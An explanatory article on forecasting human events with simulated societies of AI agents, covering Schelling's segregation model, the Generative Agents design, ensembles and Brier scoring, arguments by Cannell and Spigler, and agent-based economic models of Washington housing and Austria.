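# Forecasting human events by running AI agents in an accelerated simulated world

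## What forecasting with a simulated world involves

A simulated-world forecast is a prediction about human affairs drawn from a computer model of the people involved. The modeller fills a virtual world with software agents, which are simulated people or organisations that observe their surroundings, decide and act. The modeller gives them the circumstances of real people at some date, lets them interact and watches what happens. The idea is nearly as old as the programmable computer. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) counts forecasting among the motives for the earliest social simulations, and one of its examples is a program by the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and co-workers that simulated American presidential elections. Agents can now be built on large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text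 and can write a plausible next move for almost any person described to them. These models have revived the hope that a simulated society could run ahead of the real one and show what is coming.

### Agent-based models

An agent-based model simulates many agents separately, and the group's behaviour results from what they do rather than from an equation for the whole group. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, from around 1970, is an example small enough to work through by hand.

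In Schelling's model, red and blue agents occupy most squares of a large chessboard. An agent is content if at least a third of its neighbours on the eight surrounding squares share its colour, not counting empty squares. In every round, each agent that falls short moves to a vacant square where it would be content. A red agent with six neighbours, two of them red, has exactly a third and stays put. If one of those two red neighbours moves away, the agent has only one red neighbour out of five, so it leaves too. Its departure lowers the share for its remaining red neighbours, and some of them then move too. Schelling found that with a threshold of about a third, the board separates into solid red and blue blocks, even though every agent would have been content in a local minority.

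That result explains a tendency. It does not predict which family will leave which street next March, and Schelling did not intend it to. A detailed forecast predicts particular events, including who, what and when, and the more ambitious advocates of simulated worlds want forecasts of this kind.

A Schelling agent acts on its own colour and its neighbours' colours, and it has one possible move. In a language-model agent, a large language model writes the decisions from a description, a memory and a situation. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), the older agents followed hand-coded rules, exchanged abstract information and had no knowledge of the world, while the new ones start with a great deal of background knowledge and can gossip, persuade, misunderstand and negotiate in ordinary language. The modeller therefore no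 longer has to foresee every kind of action that might matter.

The rule a language-model agent follows is harder to read and argue with than Schelling's, because it is hidden in the model's parameters and changes with the wording of the prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues also note that when such agents settle on a shared norm, it is hard to know whether the norm arose from their interactions or the model retrieved it from its training text. This matters to forecasters because a simulated society that re-enacts what people have written about past societies could look accurate until something new happens.

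### The Generative Agents loop

Many later systems build on the design in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023), which put 25 language-model agents into Smallville, a small town in the style of a video game. The model then behind ChatGPT wrote the agents' decisions. Each agent began as one paragraph of text. John Lin's, for example, describes a helpful pharmacist whose wife is a professor and whose son studies music, and who knows a handful of neighbours to varying degrees. The software split each paragraph into phrases, stored each phrase as an initial memory, and then ran every agent through the same loop.

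At each step, the game server first sends an agent a record of everything within its visual range, including details such as an empty refrigerator. The record goes into a list of dated entries in plain English, which Park and colleagues call the memory stream.

The stream soon grows too long for the model to read in one go, so the program has to choose which memories to retrieve. It gives each one a score:

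score = recency + importance + relevance

The system first rescales each memory's recency, importance and relevance scores to run from 0 to 1. The raw recency score is multiplied by 0.995 for every simulated hour since the memory was last retrieved, so about 89% remains after a day and 43% after a week. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the memory forms; it gave tidying a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the present situation. The memories with the highest combined scores go into the prompt.

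Planning keeps the agent's day coherent. The model drafts the day in five to eight broad chunks, then breaks those into hours and the hours into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Park and colleagues explain that if the model chose each action without a plan, an agent called Klaus would eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at 1:00.

The model then uses the latest observations to choose whether the agent continues with its plan or reacts to something new. If the agent reacts, the model rewrites the rest of the plan, and if another agent is involved, the two have a conversation. The software turns the resulting sentence, which describes the agent's action, into movement on the map and updates the objects, for example by changing a coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee".

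The agent also reflects two or three times per simulated day. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, the model reads the hundred latest memories, generates three questions about them and writes conclusions, such as that Klaus is dedicated to his research. These conclusions enter the memory stream and influence later decisions.

With this design, the agents behaved in recognisably social ways over two simulated days. At the start, only Sam Moore knew that he was running for mayor, and by the end eight agents knew. The number who knew about a Valentine's Day party grew from one to thirteen, and five of the twelve invited agents came. Park and colleagues searched the memory streams and confirmed that the agents who knew had heard the news in a conversation. They also had 100 people rank interview answers for believability. The full design ranked above versions with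 parts of the memory switched off, and above human crowdworkers who role-played the same characters.

Believability doesn't establish accuracy, though, because Smallville is fictional and its mayoral race has no real result to compare against. The agents were also oddly agreeable, which would make them a poor guide to a real vote. The party's host, for example, rarely said no to a suggestion and came to profess interests she had picked up from other agents.

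### Runs, ensembles and speed

Those two days in Smallville were one run, which is a single pass of the simulation from its starting state to its end. A run moves forward in time steps, each covering a fixed or variable amount of simulated time. In each step, the agents perceive and act, and then the clock advances.

A single run shows only one possible course of events. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that in open-ended simulations, a small variation in one agent can change how the whole simulation unfolds, so a forecaster who ran the same town again might see a different candidate become the most talked about. The usual remedy is to run an ensemble, which is many runs with varied starting states or chance events, and treat the results as a spread of outcomes.

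To be useful as a forecast, the simulation must also finish before the events it predicts. Speedup is simulated time divided by the real time needed to compute it. The Smallville experiment took multiple days and thousands of dollars in fees to simulate two days, so its speedup was at most one. Suppose a campaign wants to forecast the last 21 days before an election and needs the result in 12 hours. Each run then needs a speedup of 42. If the campaign wants a thousand runs but can afford only one machine, and so has to do them one after another, each run needs a speedup of 42,000.

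Since 2023, simulation platforms have grown to as many as a million agents. Having more agents doesn't mean a simulation runs faster, and in the largest of these platforms many agents are idle at any moment and some actions don't involve the language model. *The Temporal Singularity* (Spigler, 2018), a more speculative paper, describes whole simulated civilisations living through thousands of years in a short stretch of outside time, mainly to speed up science, with the study of possible futures as a side benefit.

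### Three kinds of forecast

People use the word "forecast" for at least three kinds of output, and much of the disagreement about simulated worlds comes from confusing them. For example, the event to be forecast might be an election in three weeks between two candidates, Alder and Birch.

One run of the simulation produces a single, detailed course of events. For example, Birch does badly in the second debate, two newspapers switch sides, and Alder wins by four points. The account as a whole is almost certainly false, because every added detail is another chance to be wrong.

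A probability for each outcome leaves out most of what happened in the runs. If Alder wins 700 of 1,000 runs, the forecast is 70% for Alder and 30% for Birch. The 70% measures how often Alder wins in the simulator, and it is a good estimate of Alder's real chances only to the extent that the agents and their starting state resemble the real electorate. If the model is biased, a thousand runs will give a very precise but wrong estimate.

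A conditional forecast says what would follow if someone took a stated action. For example, Alder's staff want to know whether to skip the second debate. The modeller runs two ensembles of 1,000 runs from the same starting states. Alder wins 700 runs when made to attend and 620 when made to stay away, so the forecast is that skipping would lower Alder's chance of winning by eight percentage points. The modeller has to impose the choice because candidates tend to skip debates when they are already comfortably ahead. Sorting ordinary runs by whether Alder happened to skip would therefore make skipping look more helpful than it is.

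Both ensembles could be wrong in the same way, say by overrating Alder everywhere, and still get the difference between them roughly right. That is one reason some people trust simulation for comparisons but not for predictions. But the errors may not cancel. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that when researchers compare two interventions, minor design choices such as how a persona is worded or where the software cuts off an agent's memory can dominate the result unnoticed.

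Forecasters can also work without simulated people. In *FutureSim* (2026), a test that replays real news from after a language model's training ended, the model reads articles as they arrive and keeps updating a probability for each possible answer to a question. *FutureSim* is limited to settings where the forecaster's actions have little effect on what happens next, because larger effects would require an accurate simulation of the counterfactual world. *SocietyBench* (2026), a benchmark built on real social events, similarly distinguishes predicting how an actual event will unfold from generating a society that merely looks plausible.

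### Scoring a probability

An Alder win doesn't show that 70% was right, and a Birch win doesn't show that it was wrong. Forecasters therefore score probabilities over many questions, most often with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and what happened, counting 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that didn't. For the 70% forecast:

Alder wins: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09

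Alder loses: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The forecaster averages these over all the questions, and lower is better. Perfect foresight scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25, so a method that cannot beat 0.25 on yes-or-no questions has added nothing to a coin. (Some tests add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, which doubles the figure when there are two.)

Under this rule, forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If Alder's true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says so has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, which is better than the 0.30 expected from claiming certainty that Alder will win. Predicting a single course of events amounts to claiming certainty, so it scores either 0 or 1. Conditional forecasts are harder to score because Alder either attends the debate or doesn't, and nobody can observe what would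 have happened otherwise.

### The proposal and what it needs

In its full form, the proposal is to fill a virtual world with AI agents as capable as people, start it from the present state of the real world, run it many times at a large speedup, and read forecasts of human events off the results, detailed ones included. Software with this ambition already exists. A listing on SourceForge, a site that hosts software projects, describes MiroFish as a prediction engine that builds a "parallel world" of thousands of agents from news, policy documents and market signals, and lets the user inject new conditions and watch what follows. That is a description of a product and no evidence about its accuracy. For the forecasts to deserve trust, the proposal needs five things:

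1. Agents like people. Capability is not enough here, and can even hurt: an agent that reasons better than most voters do will misjudge how they vote.
2. A starting state, meaning what the relevant people know, own, want and plan on the day the run begins, along with the rules of the world around them. Li and Tao stress the rules, since the same population can behave quite differently under another voting system or another way of ranking posts.
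3. Enough computing. The bill grows with the number of agents, the number of decisions each one makes and the number of runs.
4. Enough speed, which is a separate matter from the amount of computing, because an agent cannot answer a remark before another agent has made it, however many machines stand ready.
5. A way to check the result, which means scoring the method on many questions whose answers neither the modeller nor the language model could have known.

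There are four main views on whether anyone can meet these needs. Optimists think detailed forecasts could become practical if simulations run fast enough and their agents behave enough like people. Others would use simulated worlds only for what-if questions, to compare actions without claiming to know what will happen. A third group thinks forecasting works better when models or humans weigh the evidence and state a probability directly, without simulating people. Some sceptics think no computing speed would be enough, because parts of the present can't be measured and small errors grow quickly.

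## The case that fast simulated people would make detailed forecasts practical

Optimists about simulated worlds think that four conditions would make detailed forecasts practical. A computer would have to reproduce how a person decides, and do it for whole populations much faster than real time. The modeller would have to be able to leave out most of the physical world without spoiling the result, and repeated runs would have to account for chance. Jacob Cannell argued for all four in *Dreams of AIXI*, a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong, and in the discussion beneath it. His larger aim was to argue that our own world is probably a simulation. That argument depends on very intelligent beings having a reason to simulate people, and the reason he gives is prediction.

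### Predicting a mind by running it

Cannell starts from AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computer program that could have produced the agent's observations so far, runs each one forward, and picks the action with the best expected result. Shorter programs count for more, with a program *l* bits long getting a weight of 2^(−*l*), so each extra bit halves its influence. No real machine could search that many programs, and Cannell treats AIXI only as a limit that real minds approach as their computing power grows. He infers from it that prediction is a form of simulation, so a program that correctly reproduced everything anyone has observed of human society would have people in it.

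Cannell himself calls AIXI a dumb algorithm and says that brains already do far better for the computing they use. If efficient minds work differently from AIXI, the fact that AIXI would simulate people doesn't establish that efficient minds would too.

Cannell also argues, without relying on AIXI, that a simulation detailed enough to predict accurately what a mind will do is equivalent to that mind, because in general the only way to learn everything a program will do is to run it. He wrote that with a perfect simulation of rhollerith, a commenter who disagreed with him, he could test millions of possible replies on it and post the one that worked. Each test would be a detailed forecast of how one person would respond to one message.

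Rhollerith answered that hardly anyone needs to know everything a program will do. The owner of a chess program wants to know that it follows the rules and wins, and a good enough programmer can work that out from the design. To illustrate, rhollerith posted a few lines of code for adding up a list of numbers, said they had never been run, and offered $10 for any input that broke them. Another reader supplied one, a list that loops back on itself so that the addition never ends. But that reader had also found the flaw by reasoning, without running the code. Rhollerith expected advanced minds to predict one another in the same way, using causal models of the few properties they cared about.

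Cannell may well be right that there is no shortcut to a full account of what one person will do and say. Programmers can reason about their programs partly because they choose designs they can understand, and nobody chose the human brain for that. But rhollerith also has a point, because someone who only wants to know who will win an election is closer to the owner of the chess program. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) applies an approach like rhollerith's. Its model learns from prediction-market data how a whole group's beliefs respond to events, which avoids the computation and fragile calibration needed to simulate each member.

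Cannell's premise also raises a moral objection. Simulated people equivalent to real ones could presumably suffer as real people do, and running many simulations would repeat that suffering in each one. One commenter warned of "a billion hellworlds." Cannell agreed that the ethics were complex but doubted that advanced minds would cripple their own intelligence over ethical concerns.

### Computers near the physical limits

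Cannell claims that a laptop-sized computer working near the limits of physics could simulate the whole Earth, with its billions of people, and get through millennia in seconds. Simulating a thousand years in ten seconds would be a speedup of about three billion. He doesn't derive this in the discussion, saying that the mathematics would need its own article, and he assumes that computing power will keep growing exponentially because it has done so in the past.

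Cannell does argue for one of the claim's premises, which he calls scale separation. An engineer can make an exact working copy of a desktop computer by copying its software and data and ignoring its molecules. Cannell thinks a brain has a similar level, at which a simulation suddenly needs little computing power and becomes nearly perfect. He argues that a brain whose computations depended on every molecule would be swamped by noise and couldn't compute anything. He estimates that a human mind contains roughly 10^15 bits, or about 125 terabytes, stored in the connections between nerve cells.

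Even if that is right, somebody still has to discover how the brain's algorithms work, which Cannell assumes will happen. A forecaster would also need the 10^15 bits that make up a mind's contents. Typical minds could fill a crowd, but predicting whether a particular minister will resign on Thursday requires something close to that minister's own memories and intentions. Cannell's argument doesn't explain how to extract such contents from several billion living people, most of whom would object. It covers only the resources needed to run a mind once its contents are in the machine.

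### Spending detail where it matters

Cannell, who draws on computer graphics for much of his argument, expects large simulations to be less detailed farther from the people inside them. Video games do this when they draw the wall in front of the player in fine detail and a distant hill only roughly.

Cannell adds a second rule, "future-historical-priority": events in the same region of space and time differ enormously in how much they affect what comes later. Under this rule, a simulator should use very little computing on the interior of the Earth, the Sun or bacteria, and a great deal on humans and computers. Cannell accepts that a butterfly in Moscow could in theory change the weather and then history, but he thinks simulating it would be an astronomically worse use of computing than simulating the insides of human heads. The simulator could also mix methods, using something like real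 physics where accuracy matters and learned statistical approximations elsewhere.

In the contest between Alder and Birch, this might mean simulating the candidates, their advisers and a few dozen editors as full agents, representing most voters as percentages by district, and reducing the physical country to a map with travel times. This would greatly reduce the computation needed, and any simulation of a society would probably need similar simplifications.

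But the modeller has to know what matters before the run begins. Simulating the editors as agents and the voters with a formula already assumes a theory of how elections work. Another LessWrong post, *models of society are built on models of agents*, argues more generally that forecasts depend on untestable assumptions about whether the main players will be people, institutions, AI models or some mixture. A careful modeller could change which players are simulated in detail, run the simulation again and see whether the answer changes. That would catch some mistakes, but only those involving players the modeller had thought to include.

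Cannell also expects accurate simulation to require more computation as the simulated world advances technologically. If people in the simulated 2030s hand many of their decisions to AI systems, those systems become some of the most important things in the world, so by his rule the simulator can't simulate them as crudely as the Earth's core.

### Averaging out accidents

Cannell handles chance by running the simulation many times. He says the accidents tend to balance out across runs, leaving a good idea of how things will develop. He ranks natural accidents by their effect on history, from asteroid impacts like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, through ice ages and then volcanoes, down to earthquakes and hurricanes. He also thinks such accidents affect modern societies less and less, but he offers no figures.

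Suppose that a storm keeps voters at home on polling day in 100 of 1,000 runs, and that Alder wins 40 of those runs and 660 of the other 900. Alder then wins 700 runs altogether, so the forecast is 70%. The ensemble also shows that Alder's chances are 40% in a storm and about 73% without one, and the campaign can use those figures when the real weather forecast arrives. (It is safe to sort runs by the weather, unlike sorting them by whether Alder skipped a debate, because candidates don't cause storms.)

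This is the most practical part of the optimists' case. But it produces only probabilities, and no number of runs will show whether there will be a storm. It also depends on accidents staying small enough to balance out, which sceptics dispute.

Cannell also accepts that forecasts would be uncertain. He says perfect knowledge of how a physical system will develop would require building the system itself. He describes using simulations of the future to explore "what-if" scenarios. An advanced alien civilisation, for example, might project how life on a young planet would turn out and then decide whether to intervene. So even Cannell, the boldest of the optimists, has in mind conditional forecasts made by someone who is choosing what to do.

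### Spigler's accelerated civilisation

Spigler wants to place a group of artificial general intelligences (AI agents with broad human-level abilities) in a simulated environment and speed it up, because the real world would be too slow for them. AI researchers already run simulated environments at high speed on a small scale. A program learning an Atari game on an ordinary desktop computer can go through thousands of frames a second, while a human player sees between 15 and 60.

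If the agents are good enough at research, they can improve the computers and algorithms they run on. The simulation then speeds up, so they can do more research in each day of outside time and speed it up further. Spigler calls the start of the first simulation capable of this the "temporal singularity".

He argues for the feedback loop and for the usefulness of speed. He says little about whether general AI is possible, beyond saying that there seems to be no strong reason against it and citing expert predictions that centre on about 2040. He estimates that the largest supercomputer could run a minimal version at some point between 2020 and 2040. He explicitly assumes that simulating the surroundings takes almost no computing, and that the total computing required is proportional to the number of agents and to the speedup, so that a hundred agents at normal speed need as much as ten agents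 at ten times normal speed.

Forecasting is only a side benefit of this faster science. Spigler suggests that such simulations would also let people study the long-term future of advanced civilisations and, "in the extreme", test new social arrangements on societies similar to ours. These uses are very different from predicting next month's events in our own society. He also says that detailed copies of our world make up a tiny fraction of the possible uses of accelerated simulation, and may be an inefficient use of the computers.

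### The view from inside and from outside

Spigler builds on Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), which distinguishes a speed explosion, in which the same minds run faster and faster, from an intelligence explosion, in which the minds themselves get better. Hutter then compares what participants in a virtual society would experience with what human observers would.

If the computer running a simulated town suddenly became a thousand times faster, and the residents' minds, clocks and surroundings all sped up together, nothing in the town would seem different to them. They could notice the change only by dealing with the outside world. An operator who took one minute to answer a question would keep them waiting for nearly 17 hours of town time, and would see those hours pass in that minute.

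A forecaster is in the operator's position, and needs a speed explosion without an intelligence explosion, because smarter simulated voters would no longer vote like the real ones. The simulation also has to make up its own wars, scandals and price rises as it runs, because the news that would matter hasn't happened yet. Spigler warns that even a moderate speedup makes it hard to keep track of what is going on inside. Software can easily count the votes in a thousand elections, but people reading at ordinary speed have to find out why Birch lost 700 of them and whether the reasons are believable.

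### Inventing and predicting

The case for accelerated societies is much stronger for invention than for prediction, because people can check an invention regardless of its origin. If simulated engineers design a better battery, real engineers can build and measure it, and real mathematicians can check a proof found in the simulation. Spigler notes that mathematics, computer science and philosophy may need little outside data, and that other sciences could alternate between fast work inside the simulation and experiments in the real world.

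In another LessWrong post, *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes*, Cannell proposed raising a community of AIs in a sealed virtual world, letting them believe they were human, and running them faster than real time so that they would invent useful technology. He didn't think their world had to resemble ours closely. The operators could falsify its neuroscience and weaken its computers to delay the residents' discovery of AI. Even a science-fiction or fantasy setting might do, provided that the residents could still work on the right technical problems.

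Any of those changes would ruin a forecast. A simulated electorate is informative only if it makes the same mistakes as the real one, with the same prejudices, gaps in knowledge and poor television debates. Inventors need only one run in a thousand to produce a working battery, and can discard the other 999. A forecaster has to count every run, because it is the full set that shows Birch will probably lose if Birch wins only one in a thousand. A forecaster also can't check the answer before the event, when it would be useful.

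Success in simulated research would therefore be very weak evidence that simulated societies can forecast human events. It would show that the agents were capable and the machines fast, but not that the agents behave like the people they represent.

### What AI progress has changed

The premise that looked most speculative in 2010 and 2018, that machines could play the part of people at all, has since gained the most support. Agents built on language models now carry out long pieces of skilled work on their own and cooperate in large teams. Populated worlds have also become cheap to run. According to The Decoder, the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology puts the cost of its sandbox world, Aivilization, at $2 per agent per month. Huxiu's *AI模拟赛道升温* (2026), a Chinese report on the simulation industry, describes MatrAIx, a project begun at Harvard and MIT that has produced 8.3 billion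 AI personas, about one for every person alive. To produce a forecast, someone still has to run these personas together.

Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville experiment and co-founded the company Simile, describes his final ambition as simulating eight billion people in TechRider's *Primele „societăți AI” prind viață*, a Romanian report. The next step, he says, is agents that talk to one another. Currently, Simile's customers put questions to simulated consumers instead of commissioning ordinary market research, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI ‘twins’ of real consumers* (Dina, 2026), which reports that the company is valued at $2 billion. Asking a simulated shopper about a new product doesn't require simulating how the rest of society changes over time.

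More capable models have done less to support the premise that agents behave like people. The sociologist James Evans told TechRider that current models tend to be servile and eager to please, which limits how well they reflect real contradictions and negative emotions. Huxiu argues that language models also have leanings of their own, so a simulation that reproduces the past may still fail to predict the future.

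Better models haven't supplied the starting state a simulation needs. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026), which tests whether language models can predict what happens next from a log of past events, explains that such logs record only part of the situation and don't show what the other participants will do next. A better model can estimate the missing information more accurately, but not with certainty.

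The list of participants may be incomplete. Most simulations create their population at the start and then let its members interact. *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* (2026) argues that people in online events appear, vanish and come back, and that later contributors need not belong to the initial population, so a forecaster has to predict who will take part as well as what they will do. For example, the video that ruins Alder's campaign may come from someone no modeller had a reason to simulate.

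## The case for what-if simulation and the case for forecasting without simulated people

Alder's campaign can't foresee that video, but it can ask what would happen if one appeared and Alder either apologised within the hour or said nothing. Many people who build simulated societies think simulation is best suited to such questions. Other forecasters want to know who will win, but think simulating the voters is a roundabout way to find out.

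### Reasons to model other than prediction

*Why Model?* (Epstein, 2008), a lecture to other builders of simulated societies, gives sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. They include explaining how something works, narrowing the range of plausible outcomes, exposing trade-offs between policies and offering options during a crisis. Epstein points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes but doesn't predict when and where the next one will strike. He and his colleagues also used agents to reconstruct the ancient Anasazi civilisation, and he considers that model explanatory but doesn't insist that it is predictive.

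Epstein argues that people who distrust models already use them. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war would unfold is running a model in their head, with hidden assumptions that nobody has checked for consistency. Once the assumptions are in a program, a modeller can change one and see what follows, or try a huge range of combinations and look for the thresholds at which the outcome changes. For example, a modeller can raise the share of like-coloured neighbours that agents want on Schelling's chessboard from a third to a half and compare the resulting patterns. The comparison is useful even though neither pattern depicts a real city.

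Someone making a decision needs more than a plausible explanation. Percy Liang, who also co-wrote the Smallville paper, discusses such decisions in *Simulation*, an essay for Simile. His examples include how productivity and culture would change at an organisation that allowed remote work, and how medical culture would shift if hospitals judged physicians on their team's results. The answers depend on how people react to one another over time. An employee may want to work from home only if close colleagues do too, so adding up separate survey answers could give the wrong total.

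Liang borrows a ranking of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Alder's case, the lowest-level question is "Who will win?" The next is about an intervention, such as "What if we make Alder skip the debate?" The highest is a counterfactual about a past event, such as "Alder skipped the debate and lost, so would attending have changed the result?" Liang thinks simulators could answer all three, but his essay is a company's research agenda and reports no test. He acknowledges that today's language models don't capture the nuances of human behaviour.

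### A housing bubble with and without easy loans

*Quantitative agent-based models* (Farmer, 2025) describes real attempts to answer what-if questions. J. Doyne Farmer, an Oxford researcher, wants to simulate whole economies from the bottom up, using agents that follow rules of thumb instead of calculating the best possible decision. He argues that national statistics contain too little information to build a detailed model. They cover only about 300 quarters since the Second World War, and one of his students compressed the standard series into about 500 bytes. Records of individual households and firms contain far more information.

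His team's model of the Washington DC housing market starts in 1997 and moves forward a month at a time, with up to 100,000 households. Each household decides whether to rent or buy, partly by assuming that recent price trends will continue. Buyers apply to a simulated bank for a loan. Sellers ask slightly more than similar houses have sold for, then cut the price if nobody buys.

The team set the rules for each part from separate records, such as census data on housing budgets, without looking at the price history the model was supposed to reproduce. They then ran the model to 2010. The simulated bubble peaked earlier than the real one and somewhat higher, and about 60% of simulated households owned their homes, compared with 65% to 70% in reality. Nobody could have made this forecast in 1997, because the team fed in the actual interest rates, lending rules and migration of later years.

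Next they changed one input at a time. The bubble was smaller when they held interest rates at their high initial level, and it almost disappeared when they kept banks lending as they had in 1997, mostly at fixed rates and with at least 20% down. Farmer concludes that looser lending was the main cause of the bubble. The Bank of England helped develop the model further, and several European central banks now use similar ones to study lending rules.

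### How a comparison can survive a bad forecast

It may seem odd to trust the comparison when the original run gets the peak wrong. But the errors enter the two calculations differently:

simulated result with the action = true result with it + error A

simulated result without the action = true result without it + error B

simulated effect = true effect + (error A − error B)

In the earlier debate example, the simulator gave Alder a 70% chance with the debate and 62% without it. If the true chances are 55% and 47%, both forecasts are 15 points too high, but the eight-point difference is correct. In the Washington model, whatever made the bubble peak early probably affected both runs. The difference between a large bubble and almost none is also much bigger than the error in the peak.

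The errors don't cancel if they depend on the action. If simulated voters pay far more attention to debates than real ones do, the simulator will exaggerate the effect of skipping one, even if it predicts ordinary elections well. If the simulated households in Farmer's model were too eager to buy when prices rose, the model would overstate the damage done by easy loans. Its rough match with the real bubble is some evidence that they weren't. But nobody can check the run in which banks kept their old rules, because the real banks in Washington changed theirs.

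A change of policy can also change how people make decisions, so rules that describe behaviour under one policy may stop working under another. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to earlier economic models in 1976. Farmer's remedy is to use agents that learn. The modeller trains them under the old policy, trains them again under the new one, and compares the results. But there are many learning methods, and Farmer says that finding the ones closest to real human decisions is still an open problem.

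In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts and what-if answers separately, using simulated households that had learned from records of real ones. The model's one-year forecasts for 2024 came within 0.8% of actual output and consumption, but its forecasts were less accurate for sudden turns such as the pandemic slump of 2020. When the researchers supplied the fall in working hours, the model reproduced the drop in consumption and output and the rebound in 2021.

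Supporters of what-if simulation would expect this pattern, since an economic model cannot predict a virus but may still trace its consequences. The test was fairly easy, though, because output falls almost automatically when people work less. For a question about government borrowing, Mi and colleagues had no real outcome to compare with, so they used the answers of an older economic model, and agreement with another model is weaker evidence than agreement with real events.

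### A simulated Austria

Farmer's programme also includes ordinary forecasts. The best-known test is *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023), which simulated Austria at one-to-one scale. The model has about 4.7 million economically active people, 4.1 million inactive people, firms in 62 industries, a government and a banking sector.

The agents are simpler than those in Smallville. Each quarter, they estimate growth and inflation with a formula based on past values. Firms use these estimates to set prices and production, then hire workers and borrow. Customers choose firms partly at random, but are more likely to buy from large firms and those with low prices. A bankruptcy can hurt a firm's suppliers and staff, who then spend less, so a downturn can spread even though the model has no formula for recessions.

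The researchers started the model from 39 different quarters between 2010 and 2019. From each one, they ran it 500 times for up to 12 quarters and averaged the results. They compared it with four rivals:

- An AR model predicts each quantity from its own previous value.
- A VAR model predicts several quantities together from their previous values.
- A VECM also includes long-run relationships between the quantities.
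- A DSGE model, the standard type at central banks, assumes that households and firms make the best choices they can, given their expectations.

The table shows the typical error in forecasts of GDP, the total output of the economy. The figures are roughly percentages, converted where necessary from the gains and losses that Poledna and colleagues report against a baseline.

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 12 quarters ahead |
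|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| AR | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
| DSGE | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| VECM | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| Agent-based | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |

The agent-based model, with nearly nine million simulated people, did about as well as a formula that uses only the last value of GDP. The VECM, which simulates no people, had the smallest errors. Most of the differences between the agent-based model and the other models are not statistically significant. The agent-based model's accuracy was still an achievement, because earlier agent-based models of whole economies had mostly reproduced general patterns, such as booms and busts, without predicting a particular country's figures.

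The test also gave the models information a forecaster wouldn't have had. The researchers used the final, revised statistics, and Austria's tables of trade between industries take four or five years to appear. They say they mainly wanted to see how well the model fits the Austrian economy, and they leave it to later work to test the model with the data available at the time.

In another exercise, the researchers gave the models the actual future path of exports, imports and government spending. The agent-based model's error at 12 quarters fell from about 3.0% to 1.3%, while the error of a version of the AR model given the same information fell from 2.9% to 1.4%. This suggests that much of the uncertainty came from outside the simulated economy. But all three are components of GDP, so knowing them reveals part of the answer. Supplying their actual path is also different from asking what would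 happen if a government chose to spend more.

An agent-based model offers more detail because its forecast can be split by industry. It was more accurate than a VAR model for construction, but its error for real estate at 12 quarters was nearly four times the VAR model's, partly because statisticians estimate much of that sector's output from assumed rents. Averaging 500 runs also removes the individual histories from the forecast, so a bank can't use it to predict which of its customers will go bankrupt.

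Later models have improved on the Austrian model. The one in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues, 2024) covered 38 countries and beat both the Austrian model's design and the AR formula by a highly significant margin. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) lists models at the Bank of Canada and the Bank of Italy among the Austrian model's successors. Farmer nevertheless says the question of whether such models can outperform mainstream ones is still open.

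In May 2020, Farmer's team predicted that Britain's GDP would fall by 21.5% in the second quarter under lockdown. The eventual figure was 22.1%. The model tracked day by day which industries lacked workers, customers or essential supplies. Farmer says that in a sense it isn't an agent-based model, because nobody in it makes decisions.

### Prediction markets in place of people

*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* goes much further in leaving people out. It tries to predict the next day's prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, two prediction markets where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. A price of 69 cents for a contract that pays $1 implies about a 69% chance of the event. The paper treats this price as a measure of what a group of people believes.

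The model's picture of the world, called its state, consists of a question and the last 16 daily prices. News articles are the events that can change it. One language model estimates how likely each article is to be the one that matters, and another predicts how far each would move the price. The forecast combines the two:

tomorrow's price = today's price + the sum of (weight of each article × its predicted move)

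In a market on a meeting between Trump and Putin, for example, news of a peace deal for Ukraine had a weight of 0.583 and a predicted move of 12 percentage points, so it added about 7 points to the forecast. An article about Britain tracking a Russian spy ship had a small weight and a predicted move of minus 2 points, so it changed the forecast little.

Nobody labels price changes with their causes, so the researchers used hindsight to create training data. A larger language model receives the prices before and after a change, along with the candidate articles, and selects the article that best explains the change. If it selects none, the forecast is no change. The two forecasting models are trained on these selections but don't receive the later price when they make a prediction. Hindsight can also produce wrong labels. In one case, the larger model attributed a fall in an Ethereum contract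 to an article reporting that the cryptocurrency was trading flat.

The system did best on price changes that the hindsight model tied to a news article. It got the direction of these changes right 84.5% of the time on Kalshi and 68.5% on Polymarket, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, given the same news, scored 71.1% and 53.4%. But these changes made up only about 19% of cases on Kalshi and 10% on Polymarket, and a forecaster can't know in advance which ones they will be.

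Across all cases, the lead mostly disappears. On Kalshi, the system predicted direction correctly 58.9% of the time, against 56.4% for GPT-5.5, but its average error was 6.1 percentage points against 6.0. On Polymarket, its average error was 4.9 points against 4.2, and several models that saw only past prices predicted direction better. The researchers suspect that automated trading moves many Polymarket prices without any news.

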